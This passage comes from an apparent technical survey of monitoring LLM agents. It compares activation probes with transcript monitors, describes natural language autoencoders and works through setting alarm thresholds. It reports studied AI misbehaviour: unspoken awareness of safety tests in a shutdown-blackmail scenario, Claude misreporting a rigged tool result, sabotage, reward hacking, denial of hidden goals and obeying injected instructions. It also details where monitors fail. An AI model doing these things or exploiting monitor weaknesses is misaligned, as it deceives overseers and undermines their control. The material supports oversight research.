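A probe can also read a model's activations before the model has decided to call a tool. *Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026) did this with GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B. One probe predicted whether the next step required a tool, and another predicted whether the next tool call would carry low, medium or high risk. Both authors work at Barclays, a bank, where an unnecessary or missing tool call could affect a trade.

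Their main probes did not use the activations directly. A sparse autoencoder, a network trained to describe an activation with a small number of active features from a very large set, first converted them. People can inspect the text that activates each feature and give it a label, such as "passwords and authentication". This costs some accuracy. On held-out data from the training benchmark, the results for both versions were:

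| Probe | GPT-OSS, sparse features | GPT-OSS, raw activations | Gemma, sparse features | Gemma, raw activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a tool needed? | 75.3% | 81.8% | 71.4% | 81.0% |
| How risky is the call? | 90.3% | 94.0% | 88.5% | 96.3% |

The risk scores look better than they are because most calls were low-risk. Labelling every call low-risk would be 88.8% accurate for the GPT-OSS sparse-feature test and 86.7% for Gemma's. The GPT-OSS probe still found 49 of the 69 high-risk calls and wrongly rated 20 others high-risk, so it could help decide which calls to examine more closely.

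The other probe is mainly useful for detecting missed tool calls. In a replay of 760 tasks, GPT-OSS failed to call a tool in 34% of the steps that required one. A log of tool calls would not contain these errors, because no call was made. The probe indicated that a tool was needed in about three-quarters of these cases. But it also wrongly indicates this in about 23% of the steps that don't need a tool. If that rate were the same in the replay, and the replay had about as many such steps as the held-out test, the monitor would raise roughly 200 false warnings and 258 correct ones.

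It is unclear how much these probes depend on the model's own decision. The GPT-OSS probe recognised steps that required a tool about equally often whether or not the model then called one. It may be detecting what the task requires, and four of its five strongest features respond to numbers or measurements. A text classifier given the same context might do as well. Tatsat and Shater didn't test one, so their study shows that the information is available before the call, but not that a monitor needs activations to get it.

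Tatsat and Shater assigned risk levels to calls from keywords in the names and functions of the tools. Reading a file is low-risk, for example, and sending an email is high-risk. A text monitor can therefore use a lookup table to label every call correctly once the agent has written it. The probe only adds an earlier warning, which matters only if the shop would use the extra time, such as by starting a slower check.

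The early warning was less reliable on another benchmark. Probes on raw activations still correctly predicted whether a tool was needed in 82 to 85% of cases, but they classified risk correctly in only 52 to 53%. In one simulated trading task, the GPT-OSS sparse-feature probe classified looking up account information as high-risk, perhaps because the surrounding conversation was about placing orders.

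Even with a perfect prediction, some questions can't be answered until later. In the refund case, a monitor can compare the amount with the price only after the model has written the call, and it can't check whether the payment went through until the call has run.

### Turning activations into text

All these probes test for something the builder chose in advance. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) instead turns an activation into a short written description, which may include something nobody thought to test for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the method at Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (May 2026).

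An NLA consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation $h$ and writes a description $z$. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average error

$$\lVert h - \hat{h}(z) \rVert^2$$

where $\hat{h}(z)$ is the rebuilt activation. If the description leaves out something important, the reconstructor can't restore it, so the verbaliser learns to include whatever helps most.

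Training has two stages. In the first, Claude Opus 4.5 summarises what a language model would need to keep in mind at the end of a text snippet. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. In the second stage, the verbaliser writes descriptions and reinforcement learning rewards those that lead to a better reconstruction, while the reconstructor keeps learning from the same descriptions. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained,

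$$1 - \frac{\text{error of the reconstruction}}{\text{error of always guessing the average activation}}$$

This was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end.

This objective doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. The two models could develop a private code, and some early runs without the first stage did produce garbled text while the reconstruction improved. For the finished NLAs, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Each change reduced reconstruction quality only slightly, so most of the useful content seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

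### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Anthropic used NLAs before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 to check whether the model recognised safety tests without saying so. In one test, Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and learns something it could use to blackmail him. In one run of this test, Claude didn't blackmail him and wrote nothing about a test, but an NLA description included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

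The researchers used the NLA to describe activations from 50 random tokens in each of Claude's responses, then had another model judge whether any of the 50 descriptions indicated awareness of a test. This judge agreed with two researchers' hand labels on 97% of 186 descriptions. A separate judge checked whether Claude said it suspected a test. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the NLA descriptions indicated awareness in more than 5% of transcripts. In seven of those ten, Claude never mentioned it.

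Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the NLA indicated awareness in 16% of tests for destructive actions while coding and on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. In ordinary conversations from users who had agreed to share their data, the rate was below 1%.

No one can check these figures against what Claude really believed. The researchers therefore tried three changes that should affect such a belief and looked at whether the NLA's results moved in the expected direction:

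- They compared tests with real use. The rates were low for real use, and the two flagged transcripts among 50 from Anthropic's own coding sessions were both conversations about designing evaluations.
- They steered the model by adding or subtracting a direction for being under test. On all six evaluations they tried, adding it increased the awareness that the NLA reported, and subtracting it reduced it.
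- They had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic. The rate fell or stayed the same in every one, though several of the differences could be chance.

This is fairly strong evidence that NLAs detect something related to awareness of being tested, especially because the changes also had an effect where Claude said nothing about it. The 26% figure depends on the choice of 50 tokens and on counting a transcript if a single description mentions a test, so it isn't the probability that Claude recognises a SWE-bench problem as a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the rates only to compare evaluations or conditions.

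In the blackmail test, the NLA flagged fewer transcripts than contained a written suspicion, so a monitor that read the responses would have done better. The suspicion took up a small part of a long response, and the randomly sampled tokens usually fell elsewhere. Even the NLA's descriptions of neighbouring tokens didn't mention it.

Researchers could also try to detect this awareness by asking Claude afterwards whether it thought it was in a test. They preferred NLAs because the question might prompt Claude to notice clues it had missed, and because Claude might not answer honestly. They accept that a linear probe might also work, but they didn't compare these methods on the same transcripts. The advantage of NLAs is therefore clearest when the overseer doesn't yet know what to look for.

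Anthropic tested NLAs in an auditing game, where an AI agent had to discover the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model without access to the model's training data. Agents with an NLA succeeded in 12 to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools.

### Invented details

NLA descriptions contain many false claims. For a line of verse about a man and a carrot, one description quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket", which weren't in the prompt. For a text about Korean historical records, another named a source the text didn't mention. Descriptions are right about the general subject more often than about the details. Further training didn't reduce the rate of false claims, even though true claims contributed more to the reconstruction than false ones.

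The verbaliser may invent quotations, names and claims about what the model is thinking, but a reader can check only the quotations and names against the transcript. Because the verbaliser is a full language model, it can also draw conclusions that the original model never drew. A linear probe can give a misleading score, but it can't invent an explanation for it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust a claim more if it recurs in the descriptions of several tokens, and then look for other evidence. In one case, they rigged a tool to return 492 as the answer to a sum, but Claude reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The NLA descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before using the tool and relied on that result. A separate analysis of which features influenced the answer supported this. The transcript was enough to detect that Claude had misreported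 the tool's output, and the activations helped to explain why.

An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation it describes, so it suits an investigation of selected transcripts better than continuous monitoring.

### Which monitor did better

The table includes McKenzie and colleagues' earlier test on high-stakes messages, where both kinds of monitor judged the same conversations.

| Cases | Better result | What else could explain it |
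|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by agents, with no chain of thought for the text monitors | Probes, slightly on AUROC and clearly on recall at 1% false positives | The probes had about 153,000 training examples, and the agents had read instructions that the text monitors lacked |
| False denials of a hidden goal, with the reasoning removed | Probes and self-report about equal | The original reasoning had revealed the lies |
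| Reward hacking, with the chain of thought available | Probes caught cases that text monitors missed, according to Goodfire | The outcome depends on equal false positive rates and on what counts as a hack |
| When Qwen will stop reasoning | Probes and word counts, by a wide margin | GPT-5.2 had few or no examples of Qwen's habits |
| Following a professor's hint, familiar questions | GPT-5.2 | The probes had fewer cues that a general reader would recognise |
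| Following a professor's hint, new kind of question | Attention probe | The same probe type failed on a similar task about agreeing with users |
| Qwen's stated confidence, new subject | None was useful, and probes did worst | The monitors lacked the answer that Qwen was rating |
| High-stakes messages | The largest prompted text monitor | It used far more computation, and probes overtook it after training on examples from deployment |
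| Risk of a tool call before the agent writes it | Probes gave some warning | No text monitor had the chance to predict it |
| Risk of a tool call once written | A rule based on the tool's name | The researchers had defined the risk levels that way |
| Unspoken awareness of being tested | NLA | Nobody can observe the model's belief directly |
| Written suspicion of being tested | Text monitor | The NLA covered only 50 tokens per response |

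## Setting an alarm threshold

Both kinds of monitor produce a score, and someone has to decide how high a score justifies holding up a refund. A good AUROC isn't enough to set this threshold, because it doesn't reflect how rare bad cases are or how often the monitor checks each task.

### When bad tasks are rare

Suppose an agent handles a million tasks, 100 of them bad, and its monitor has 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate.

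| | Bad tasks | Harmless tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 80 | 9,999 | 10,079 |
| No alarm | 20 | 989,901 | 989,921 |

The share of alarms that are real is called precision, and here it is 80/10,079, or about 0.8%. If a person needs five minutes to check each alarm, finding the 80 bad tasks takes 840 hours. In general, with recall $r$, false positive rate $f$ and a share $\pi$ of bad tasks,

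$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

On a test set where half the cases are bad, the same monitor would have a precision of 98.8%. Its AUROC would be the same in both settings, because AUROC doesn't depend on $\pi$. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends reporting precision and recall for rare events, but warns that precision is misleading if those events are too common in the test set. It also advises researchers to compare detectors only at false positive rates low enough for people to handle.

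For half of the alarms to be real at 80% recall, the monitor could raise only one false alarm per 12,500 harmless tasks. Computer security has had the same problem for decades. Stefan Axelsson argued in 2000 that a system for detecting intruders on a network needs a very low false-alarm rate to be useful. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), most machine-learning detectors still had false-alarm rates of around 1 in 100, and only rare exceptions reached 1 in 1,000.

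One way to choose a threshold is to minimise a weighted sum of error rates on validation data. Kramár and colleagues did this for their Gemini probes, giving the false positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of the miss rate because real attacks are rare. The weights apply to rates, not to individual errors, so if one request in 10,000 were an attack, one missed attack would still count about as much as 1,000 false alarms.

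The other way to choose a threshold is to set a limit on false alarms and catch as many bad cases as possible within it. This is easier when nobody can estimate how bad a missed case would be but the team knows how many alarms its staff can review.

### False alarms add up over a task

An agent may take dozens of steps to finish a task, and a monitor that checks every step has a chance to raise a false alarm at each one. If each of $n$ harmless steps has false-alarm probability $p$, independently of the others, all of them stay quiet with probability $(1-p)^n$. The probability of at least one false alarm is therefore

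$$1-(1-p)^n$$

| False-alarm rate per step | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.0% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% | 99.4% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 18.2% | 63.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 9.5% |

A monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate per step would interrupt 40% of harmless ten-step tasks. To interrupt only 5% of them, it would need a rate of about 0.5% per step.

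Steps in the same task are rarely independent. An angry complaint stays in the agent's context throughout the task and may raise the score every time. If the false alarms always occur together, a ten-step task has the same 5% rate as a single step. If they never occur together, the rate is 50%, which is worse than under independence. Gao gives these limits as

$$p \le R \le \min(1, np)$$

where $R$ is the false-alarm rate per task. Measuring the rate per step more precisely can't narrow this range, because the answer depends on how alarms cluster within tasks.

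The builder can avoid the problem by setting the threshold on whole tasks. Each harmless task gets the highest score of any of its steps. A refund whose steps score 0.1, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2 counts as 0.7, and the shop chooses a threshold that few of these task scores exceed. The task scores already reflect any correlation between steps, so nobody has to estimate it. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, similarly define a false alarm as a safe sequence in which any step crosses the threshold. In their tests on maths problems and harmful conversations, one fixed threshold was competitive with more elaborate statistical tests and usually raised alarms earlier.

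The tasks used to set the threshold must be about as long as those in deployment. The same accumulation can happen over the tokens of a single prompt, as Kramár and colleagues found. One of their probes had 20 sets of weights, took the highest score each set gave to any token, and added up those scores. With a threshold chosen on short prompts, it flagged 1.12% of short harmless coding requests. It flagged 82.14% when the researchers surrounded such requests with code from public repositories, which made the prompts more than 900,000 tokens long on average. The probe they selected for further experiments averaged scores over ten neighbouring tokens before taking the maximum, and its false positive rate rose only from 0.7% to 1.23%. An ordinary attention probe had no false alarms on the long prompts, but it missed 88% of the long attacks.

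Taking the highest score also ignores evidence that builds up slowly. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, monitored an agent that operates a desktop computer, using only visible signs such as repeated actions, long outputs and phrases like "going in circles". Their monitor keeps a running total of suspicion $W_t$ and updates it at every step:

$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + S_t - 0.5)$$

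where $S_t$ is the step's suspicion score. Several slightly suspicious steps can together raise an alarm, while ordinary steps bring the total back towards zero. The threshold for $W_t$ still comes from whole successful tasks.

With a 10% limit on false alarms, CURA raised alarms on 6.6% of successful tasks and caught 42.3% of failures, half of them at least 31 steps before the end. CURA was predicting task failure, which is much more common than deliberate harm. The study also shows that AUROC is a poor guide to how well a monitor works as an alarm. After the tasks had finished, CURA's combined risk score had an AUROC of 0.828, compared with 0.802 for counting the tokens the agent wrote, a difference that could be due to chance. But when the monitors had to raise alarms during the task, with a 20% limit on false alarms, CURA caught 56% of failures and the token count caught 38%.

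### How many harmless tasks are enough

A threshold needs a safety margin to reliably keep the false positive rate within a 5% limit. If the threshold is set so that exactly 5% of a sample of harmless tasks exceed it, the true rate will be above the limit about half the time, because the sample is as likely to contain slightly too few high scores as slightly too many. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, found this when they simulated 1,000 datasets.

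How large the margin must be depends on the number of tasks. Suppose the shop has $m$ independent harmless tasks and sets the threshold at the highest of their scores. Let $c$ be the score that exactly 5% of all harmless tasks would exceed. The shop's threshold is too low only if it falls below $c$, which happens only if all $m$ tasks score below $c$. Each does so with probability 0.95, so the probability of a bad threshold is $0.95^m$. For 95% confidence, this must be at most 0.05:

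$$0.95^m \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} = 58.4$$

The shop therefore needs at least 59 harmless tasks. For a 10% limit, the same calculation with 0.90 gives 28.4, or 29 tasks. (Tong and colleagues print 45 for this case, but their formula gives 45 for a 5% limit at 90% confidence.)

With the minimum number of tasks, the threshold is very cautious. The highest of 59 scores is exceeded on average by only 1 in 60 new harmless tasks, well below the 5% limit, and recall suffers. A larger sample lets the shop use a lower threshold with the same confidence. If the threshold is the $r$-th highest score, it is too low only when fewer than $r$ of the tasks score above $c$. For a limit $\alpha$, the condition is

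$$\sum_{j=0}^{r-1} \binom{m}{j} \alpha^j (1-\alpha)^{m-j} \le 0.05$$

This gives the following minimum numbers of harmless tasks:

| False-alarm limit | Threshold at the highest score | At the second highest | At the third highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

A limit of one false alarm per 12,500 tasks, as in the earlier example, would require about 37,400 harmless tasks.

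Some methods need far fewer harmless tasks because they give a weaker guarantee. Schirmer and colleagues distinguish a threshold that keeps the false-alarm rate within the limit with high probability from one that only keeps the average rate over many possible samples within it. Nineteen harmless tasks are enough for an average guarantee of 5%, with the threshold at the highest score. But the true rate would then exceed 5% with probability $0.95^{19}$, or 38%, so someone deploying a monitor once, with one sample, will usually want the stronger guarantee. The monitor in *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which predicts an agent's failure from its actions and their results, has the average guarantee. With a nominal 10% limit, it caught between 56.1% and 93.0% of failed runs, depending on the benchmark.

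Neither guarantee covers recall, so a monitor with a certified threshold can still catch nothing. To estimate recall, the builder also needs bad cases, and a small sample of them gives an imprecise estimate. For example, catching 2 of 38 bad cases is compatible with a true recall anywhere from 0.6% to 17.8%.

The calculation also assumes that the tasks are independent and come from the same source as those in deployment. Fifty-nine refunds from the same customer, for example, would not be independent. Tied scores can also push the false positive rate over the limit, and they are especially likely with a language model that tends to give round suspicion scores such as 70 or 80. If the threshold is 80 and several harmless tasks score exactly 80, the monitor should raise an alarm only for scores above 80.

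### Four monitors put to the test

Gao applied these rules to monitors on four benchmarks. On each benchmark, he compared a transcript monitor (which he calls "observable"), an activation monitor and a combination of the two. He set thresholds on separate harmless cases with 95% confidence, then measured how the monitors performed on test cases.

| Benchmark | What the monitor predicted | Transcript monitor |
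|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs, from McKenzie and colleagues' work | Whether the input describes a high-stakes situation | Word-based classifier |
| Refusal prediction | Whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request, before it writes anything | Word features and forecasts by a 14B Qwen model |
| AgentDojo | Whether an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B will carry out an instruction hidden in a tool result | The same, with information about the tools |
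| ST-WebAgentBench | Whether an agent using a customer-management program will fail its task | Similar to AgentDojo's |

In the results below, the false-alarm columns give the rate that each threshold produced on test cases.

| Benchmark and monitor | AUROC | Recall, 5% limit | False alarms, 5% limit | Recall, 10% limit | False alarms, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes: transcript | 0.940 | 37.8% | 0.3% | 66.6% | 5.0% |
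| High stakes: activation | 0.945 | 50.0% | 1.0% | 64.6% | 2.0% |
| High stakes: combined | 0.957 | 64.2% | 0.7% | 74.2% | 2.3% |
| Refusal: transcript | 0.899 | 61.3% | 4.7% | 74.1% | 11.8% |
| Refusal: activation | 0.934 | 71.9% | 1.8% | 77.8% | 8.7% |
| Refusal: combined | 0.935 | 71.9% | 2.4% | 78.2% | 9.1% |
| AgentDojo: transcript | 0.786 | 5.3% | 2.7% | 57.9% | 20.0% |
| AgentDojo: activation | 0.803 | 5.3% | 0% | 52.6% | 18.7% |
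| AgentDojo: combined | 0.799 | 2.6% | 0% | 57.9% | 20.0% |
| ST-WebAgentBench: transcript | 0.850 | – | – | – | – |
| ST-WebAgentBench: activation | 0.874 | – | – | – | – |
| ST-WebAgentBench: combined | 0.871 | – | – | – | – |

Activations were most valuable on high-stakes inputs. Adding them to the transcript monitor raised AUROC by less than 0.02, but recall at the 5% limit rose from .378 to .642, a gain of 26 percentage points (95% interval 15 to 43). The activation monitor alone reached .500, though its lead over the transcript monitor could be due to chance. At the 10% limit, the gain from combining the two monitors shrank to 8 points and could also be due to chance.

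Some of the gain at 5% may come from how the thresholds were set. Gao had only 69 harmless inputs, so each monitor's threshold had to be its highest score on them. This made the thresholds noisy, and the transcript monitor happened to get the strictest one. The transcript monitor also only counted words. In McKenzie and colleagues' tests, the largest prompted language model did better than the probe, so Gao's result doesn't show that activations would add as much to a strong text monitor.

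The evidence is clearer for refusals, where the activation monitor had higher recall and fewer false alarms than the transcript monitor. About a fifth of the test requests also appeared in the benchmark's training set, but on the 762 that did not, the combined monitor was still 8 points ahead at the 5% limit. However, no monitor on either benchmark reached 80% recall at both limits. Gao chose that as the minimum for a usable alarm, but another user might accept less.

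### What went wrong on AgentDojo

Gao ran the AgentDojo agent ten times on each case and treated the ten attempts as one unit. A case counted as a detection if any attempt in which the agent obeyed the hidden instruction scored above the threshold, and as a false alarm if any attempt in which it ignored the instruction did. Of the 82 cases, 38 had at least one attempt in which the agent obeyed and 75 had at least one in which it didn't, so 31 had both and could count as both a detection and a false alarm.

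The probe that had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of the 38 positive cases at the 5% limit was a secondary monitor that averaged activations over the whole request. At the 10% limit it caught four. Its AUROC compares single attempts, whereas its recall counts whole cases. Each case has ten attempts, so a harmless case has ten chances to produce a high score, which pushes the threshold up. This accumulation partly explains the gap between the probe's AUROC and its recall, so a builder should measure both on the same unit.

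The way retries were counted also changed the results for the other monitors. When Gao later counted only the first attempt at each case, the transcript monitor caught 5 of 14 positive cases at the 5% limit, instead of 2 of 38. These are too few cases to establish that a single attempt is easier to monitor, but a company whose agent gets one attempt shouldn't rely on a threshold or recall figure from a test that allowed ten.

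At the 10% limit, recall was better, but the false-alarm rate exceeded the limit. The main activation monitor raised false alarms on 14 of 75 harmless cases (18.7%), and the other two on 15 each (20%). Chance is unlikely to explain this. The activation threshold was the fifth-highest of 100 harmless scores. If the test cases had come from the same distribution as those 100, Gao should have seen about four false alarms, and the probability of 14 or more would have been 0.17%. The two sets contained different user tasks, and the guarantee doesn't cover that kind of change.

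False alarms can also be concentrated in one application, which an average doesn't show. At the 5% limit, both of the transcript monitor's false alarms came from tasks in Slack, a workplace messaging program. Its false positive rate was 14% there, compared with 2.7% overall, so the overall rate would have been a large underestimate for a team that used the agent only in Slack.

Gao set no threshold for ST-WebAgentBench because it had only 23 independent harmless task types for setting one, fewer than the 29 needed for a 10% limit. A monitor without a threshold never raises an alarm, so its false positive rate is zero, which a careless author could report as a success.

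### How far the audit can be trusted

Gao's results are good evidence that an alarm can perform poorly despite a high AUROC, since a few clear cases are enough to show that. They are much weaker evidence of how often this happens, because he is the only author, the agents ran on small open models, and he chose the four benchmarks from a larger set of experiments that was not a random sample.

Gao's plan required 40 positive cases, but AgentDojo had 38, and it covered one kind of attack. Both agent experiments used activations from a single layer of one 7B model. Gao had seen earlier results for the high-stakes and refusal benchmarks before he settled on the analysis. The comparisons were also unequal in computation, because most of the transcript monitors used forecasts from a 14B model, while the probes reused activations that the agent had already computed. A probe that only matches such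 a monitor could still be the better choice because it needs less computation, but Gao didn't measure the cost of reviews or interventions.

In an exploratory experiment, Gao trained the refusal monitor to rank cases well specifically at false positive rates up to 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but its recall at the 10% limit rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, with fewer false alarms. Choosing between the two versions by AUROC would have meant picking the one that did worse at that limit. The same approach aimed at 5% made recall much worse, so the method isn't reliable.

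### Why a threshold goes out of date

A threshold can also stop working because the agent changes. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) fitted linear probes to two open models, updated the models and tested the old probes on the new activations. Quantization, which stores a model's weights with less precision to save memory, did little harm. Fine-tuning with small added sets of weights lowered AUROC by at least 0.05 in 43 to 54% of tests, depending on the method.

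Recall at strict false positive limits often fell more than one would expect from the drop in AUROC. For probes that detect high-stakes requests, the median loss across all updates was 0.014 in AUROC but 12 percentage points in recall at a 1% false positive rate. In a follow-up test, realigning the new activations with the old ones fixed all 111 probes that needed repair, without labels. The shop would still have to set a new threshold afterwards, since the scores may have shifted.

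It might seem easier to let the threshold adjust itself. A common rule raises it a little after each alarm and lowers it slightly after each quiet task:

$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \eta\,(e_t - \alpha)$$

Here, $q_t$ is the threshold, $e_t$ is 1 if task $t$ raises an alarm and 0 otherwise, $\alpha$ is the target alarm rate and $\eta$ sets how fast the threshold adjusts. The rule keeps the long-run alarm rate close to $\alpha$ without any labels, but Atarmla (2026) shows mathematically in *The Price of Self-Calibration* that it also hides problems.

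Suppose $\eta$ is 0.05 and a faulty update permanently raises every score by 2 points. The monitor produces about 2/0.05 = 40 extra alarms before the threshold has also risen by 2 points. The alarm rate then returns to normal, although the fault remains. If scores rise gradually by 0.0001 per task, the alarm rate increases by only 0.2 percentage points, however far the scores eventually rise. A steady alarm rate is therefore no evidence that the agent is behaving as before. Anyone who uses the rule should keep a record of the threshold, because its movement reveals the change.

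### A procedure for either kind of monitor

A fixed threshold with scheduled checks is easier to interpret. The same steps work for a probe and for a language model that reads transcripts.

1. Define one task, including any retries, and decide when the monitor reads it and what an alarm does. For the shop, a task could be everything the agent does about one complaint.
2. Choose the limit from the number of alarms that people can review. If the shop handles 20,000 complaints a month and its staff can check 200 alarms, the limit is 1%. Use the expected share of bad tasks to work out the precision, and reconsider the whole plan if nearly every alarm would be false.
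3. Collect harmless tasks from real use that played no part in fitting the monitor, choosing its layer or writing its prompt. Count closely related tasks as one. For a 1% limit, the shop needs at least 299 and would do better with several times that number. People should examine the highest-scoring tasks by hand, because one undetected bad refund among them could set the threshold far too high. They should remove a task only if it really is bad, never because its score is inconvenient.
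4. Run the complete monitor on each task and record the highest score, or the highest running total. Find the lowest threshold that the sample size allows, and raise an alarm only above it. If there are too few tasks for the limit, collect more or accept a higher limit.
5. Freeze everything that affects the score. For a probe, this means the agent's weights, the layer, the probe's weights and the pooling rule. For a language-model monitor, it means the exact model version, the prompt and the sampling settings. A provider that updates a model under the same name can change its scores without warning.
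6. Run a single final test, as when choosing a layer, on new tasks that include bad ones. Report the numbers of alarms and cases as well as the rates, and give separate results for each tool or type of task.
7. Recheck on a fixed schedule and whenever the agent, its tools, its instructions or the monitor changes. Between checks, watch the overall alarm rate, which is close to the false positive rate when bad tasks are rare. If it rises from 1% to 3%, either harmless tasks have started to score higher or something is seriously wrong, and someone should read a sample of the alarms to find out. A fall in recall won't show up in the alarm rate, so the shop should also plant known bad tasks at regular intervals and count how many the monitor catches.

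## Using both kinds of monitor in one system

A developer with both kinds of monitor, each with its own threshold, still has to decide how much of the agent's work each one checks. A language model that reads every transcript can detect problems that nobody trained a probe to find, but it may take as much compute to run as the agent. A probe can score every token with almost no extra compute, but a high score doesn't show what went wrong. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI now combine the two, usually by using a probe's scores to select what a language model examines.

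### What each kind of monitor costs

| Cost | Probe | Language model reading transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computation | Tiny for a linear probe | Up to that of running the agent a second time |
| Delay | Almost none, because the score is ready as soon as the model has processed the token | The time to read the transcript and produce a verdict |
| Storage | Little in use, but a lot for training | The transcripts, which most companies keep anyway |
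| Engineering access | The weights, and software that exposes the activations | The logs |
| After an update to the agent | New activations, a refitted or realigned probe and a new threshold | A new test and perhaps a new threshold, but often the same prompt |
| Explaining an alarm | A score, so someone has to read the transcript | Quoted lines that a person can check |
| Models run by others | Only if the provider runs the probe | Any model whose transcripts are available |

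A linear probe on Llama-3.3-70B uses activations the model has already computed, so it adds only 8,192 multiplications per token. The model itself does roughly 70 billion, about one for each parameter. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their Gemini probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model classifier.

These figures leave out most of the work and resources a probe requires. Someone has to label thousands of examples, run the model on them and store the activations. Activations from one layer of Llama-3.3-70B take up 16 kilobytes per token, so 100,000 training transcripts of 2,000 tokens each fill 3.3 terabytes. Engineers also have to extract activations from software that normally returns only text. Some probes need extra computation too, such as those that Hollinsworth and colleagues apply to a question added at the end of the transcript.

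Delay matters most when the monitor has to approve an action before it happens. If the shop holds each refund until a language model has read the complaint, the customer has to wait. A probe or a fixed rule adds almost no delay. For checks that a rule can express, such as whether a refund exceeds the price, a rule also needs the least computation.

A language model that flags a refund can quote the price and the refund amount, and a member of staff can check both in seconds. These quotations are more useful than the model's stated reasons, which may not be what led to its verdict. A probe's scores for individual tokens can show where to look in the transcript, but a person or another model still has to work out what happened there.

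### A probe that chooses what the reviewer reads

Suppose a provider runs refund agents for many shops. The agents handle a million tasks, of which 1,000 are bad. A probe flags 5% of all tasks. A language model acts as the reviewer and reads those 50,000 tasks plus a random 5% of the other 950,000, for a total of 97,500 tasks, or 9.75%.

The probe's recall is 90% and the reviewer's is 80%. We assume the reviewer is equally likely to recognise a bad task whether or not the probe flagged it.

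| Bad tasks | Total | Read by the reviewer | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the probe | 900 | 900 | 720 |
| Missed by the probe | 100 | 5 | 4 |
| All | 1,000 | 905 | 724 |

The system catches 72.4% of bad tasks, compared with 80% if the reviewer read everything. In general, with probe recall $r_p$, reviewer recall $r_v$ and a random sample of share $s$,

$$r_{\text{system}} = r_v\,[\,r_p + s\,(1 - r_p)\,]$$

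The random sample contributes only four of the 724 catches, so its main purpose is to measure what the probe misses. Without it, the provider would know only about bad tasks that the probe had flagged, and the probe would seem to have perfect recall. Each catch in the sample represents about 20 similar tasks among those the probe passed, so four catches suggest that the reviewer would have recognised about 80 bad tasks there. The probe's estimated recall on bad tasks that the reviewer can recognise is therefore 720/800, or 90%.

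This estimate is rough because it rests on a count of only four, which is compatible with a true average between about 1 and 10. The probe's recall could therefore be anywhere from 78% to 97%. The sample also provides no information about bad tasks that the reviewer can't recognise, but it can supply training examples of the kind that the probe misses.

The assumption of independence has a limited effect on the result. The system would catch the full 80% if the reviewer could recognise only tasks that the probe also flags, and 70.5% if the reviewer could recognise every task that the probe misses.

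Filtering also reduces false alarms. If the reviewer wrongly flags 1% of the harmless tasks it reads, the two-stage system produces 966 false alarms instead of 9,990. The actual reduction is probably smaller, because the reviewer may be more likely to flag harmless tasks that the probe also flagged.

The provider could instead raise an alarm whenever either monitor flags a task. If the reviewer read everything, the two monitors together would catch 98% of bad tasks. But the probe alone would produce about 49,100 false alarms, so the provider would need to give it a much stricter threshold.

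Alternatively, the provider can spend the savings on a better reviewer. Since the reviewer reads about a tenth of the tasks, the provider can afford one that costs ten times as much per task. If the better reviewer has a recall of 90% instead of 80%, the system catches 81.5%, slightly more than the 80% the cheaper reviewer would catch by reading everything.

For a small deployment, the probe may not be worth building. Suppose the probe's labels, engineering and testing would cost a shop 20,000 euros, and a language model can review a complaint for 2 cents. Filtering with the probe saves about 1.8 cents per complaint, so the probe pays for itself after 1.1 million complaints. At 20,000 complaints a month, that takes more than four and a half years, and the shop will probably have changed its agent several times by then.

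### Keeping the system working after an update

An update to the agent can make the filter worse without causing a visible fault. If the probe's recall falls from 90% to 60%, the system's recall falls from 72.4% to 49.6%. The reviewer then finds fewer bad tasks, so the new agent could appear to behave better. The random sample would eventually reveal the problem, because the expected number of bad tasks caught there would rise from 4 to 16.

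Duan found that fine-tuning often harms old probes, which is a reason to test the probe before the new agent goes into use. The stored activations come from the old model, so the builder should keep the labelled texts as well. The builder can then run the new model on those texts to get new activations, and use them to realign or refit the probe and choose a new threshold.

When the model changes, the builder can reuse labels for a property of the input, such as whether the stakes are high, but has to replace labels for the model's future behaviour by running the new model on each case.

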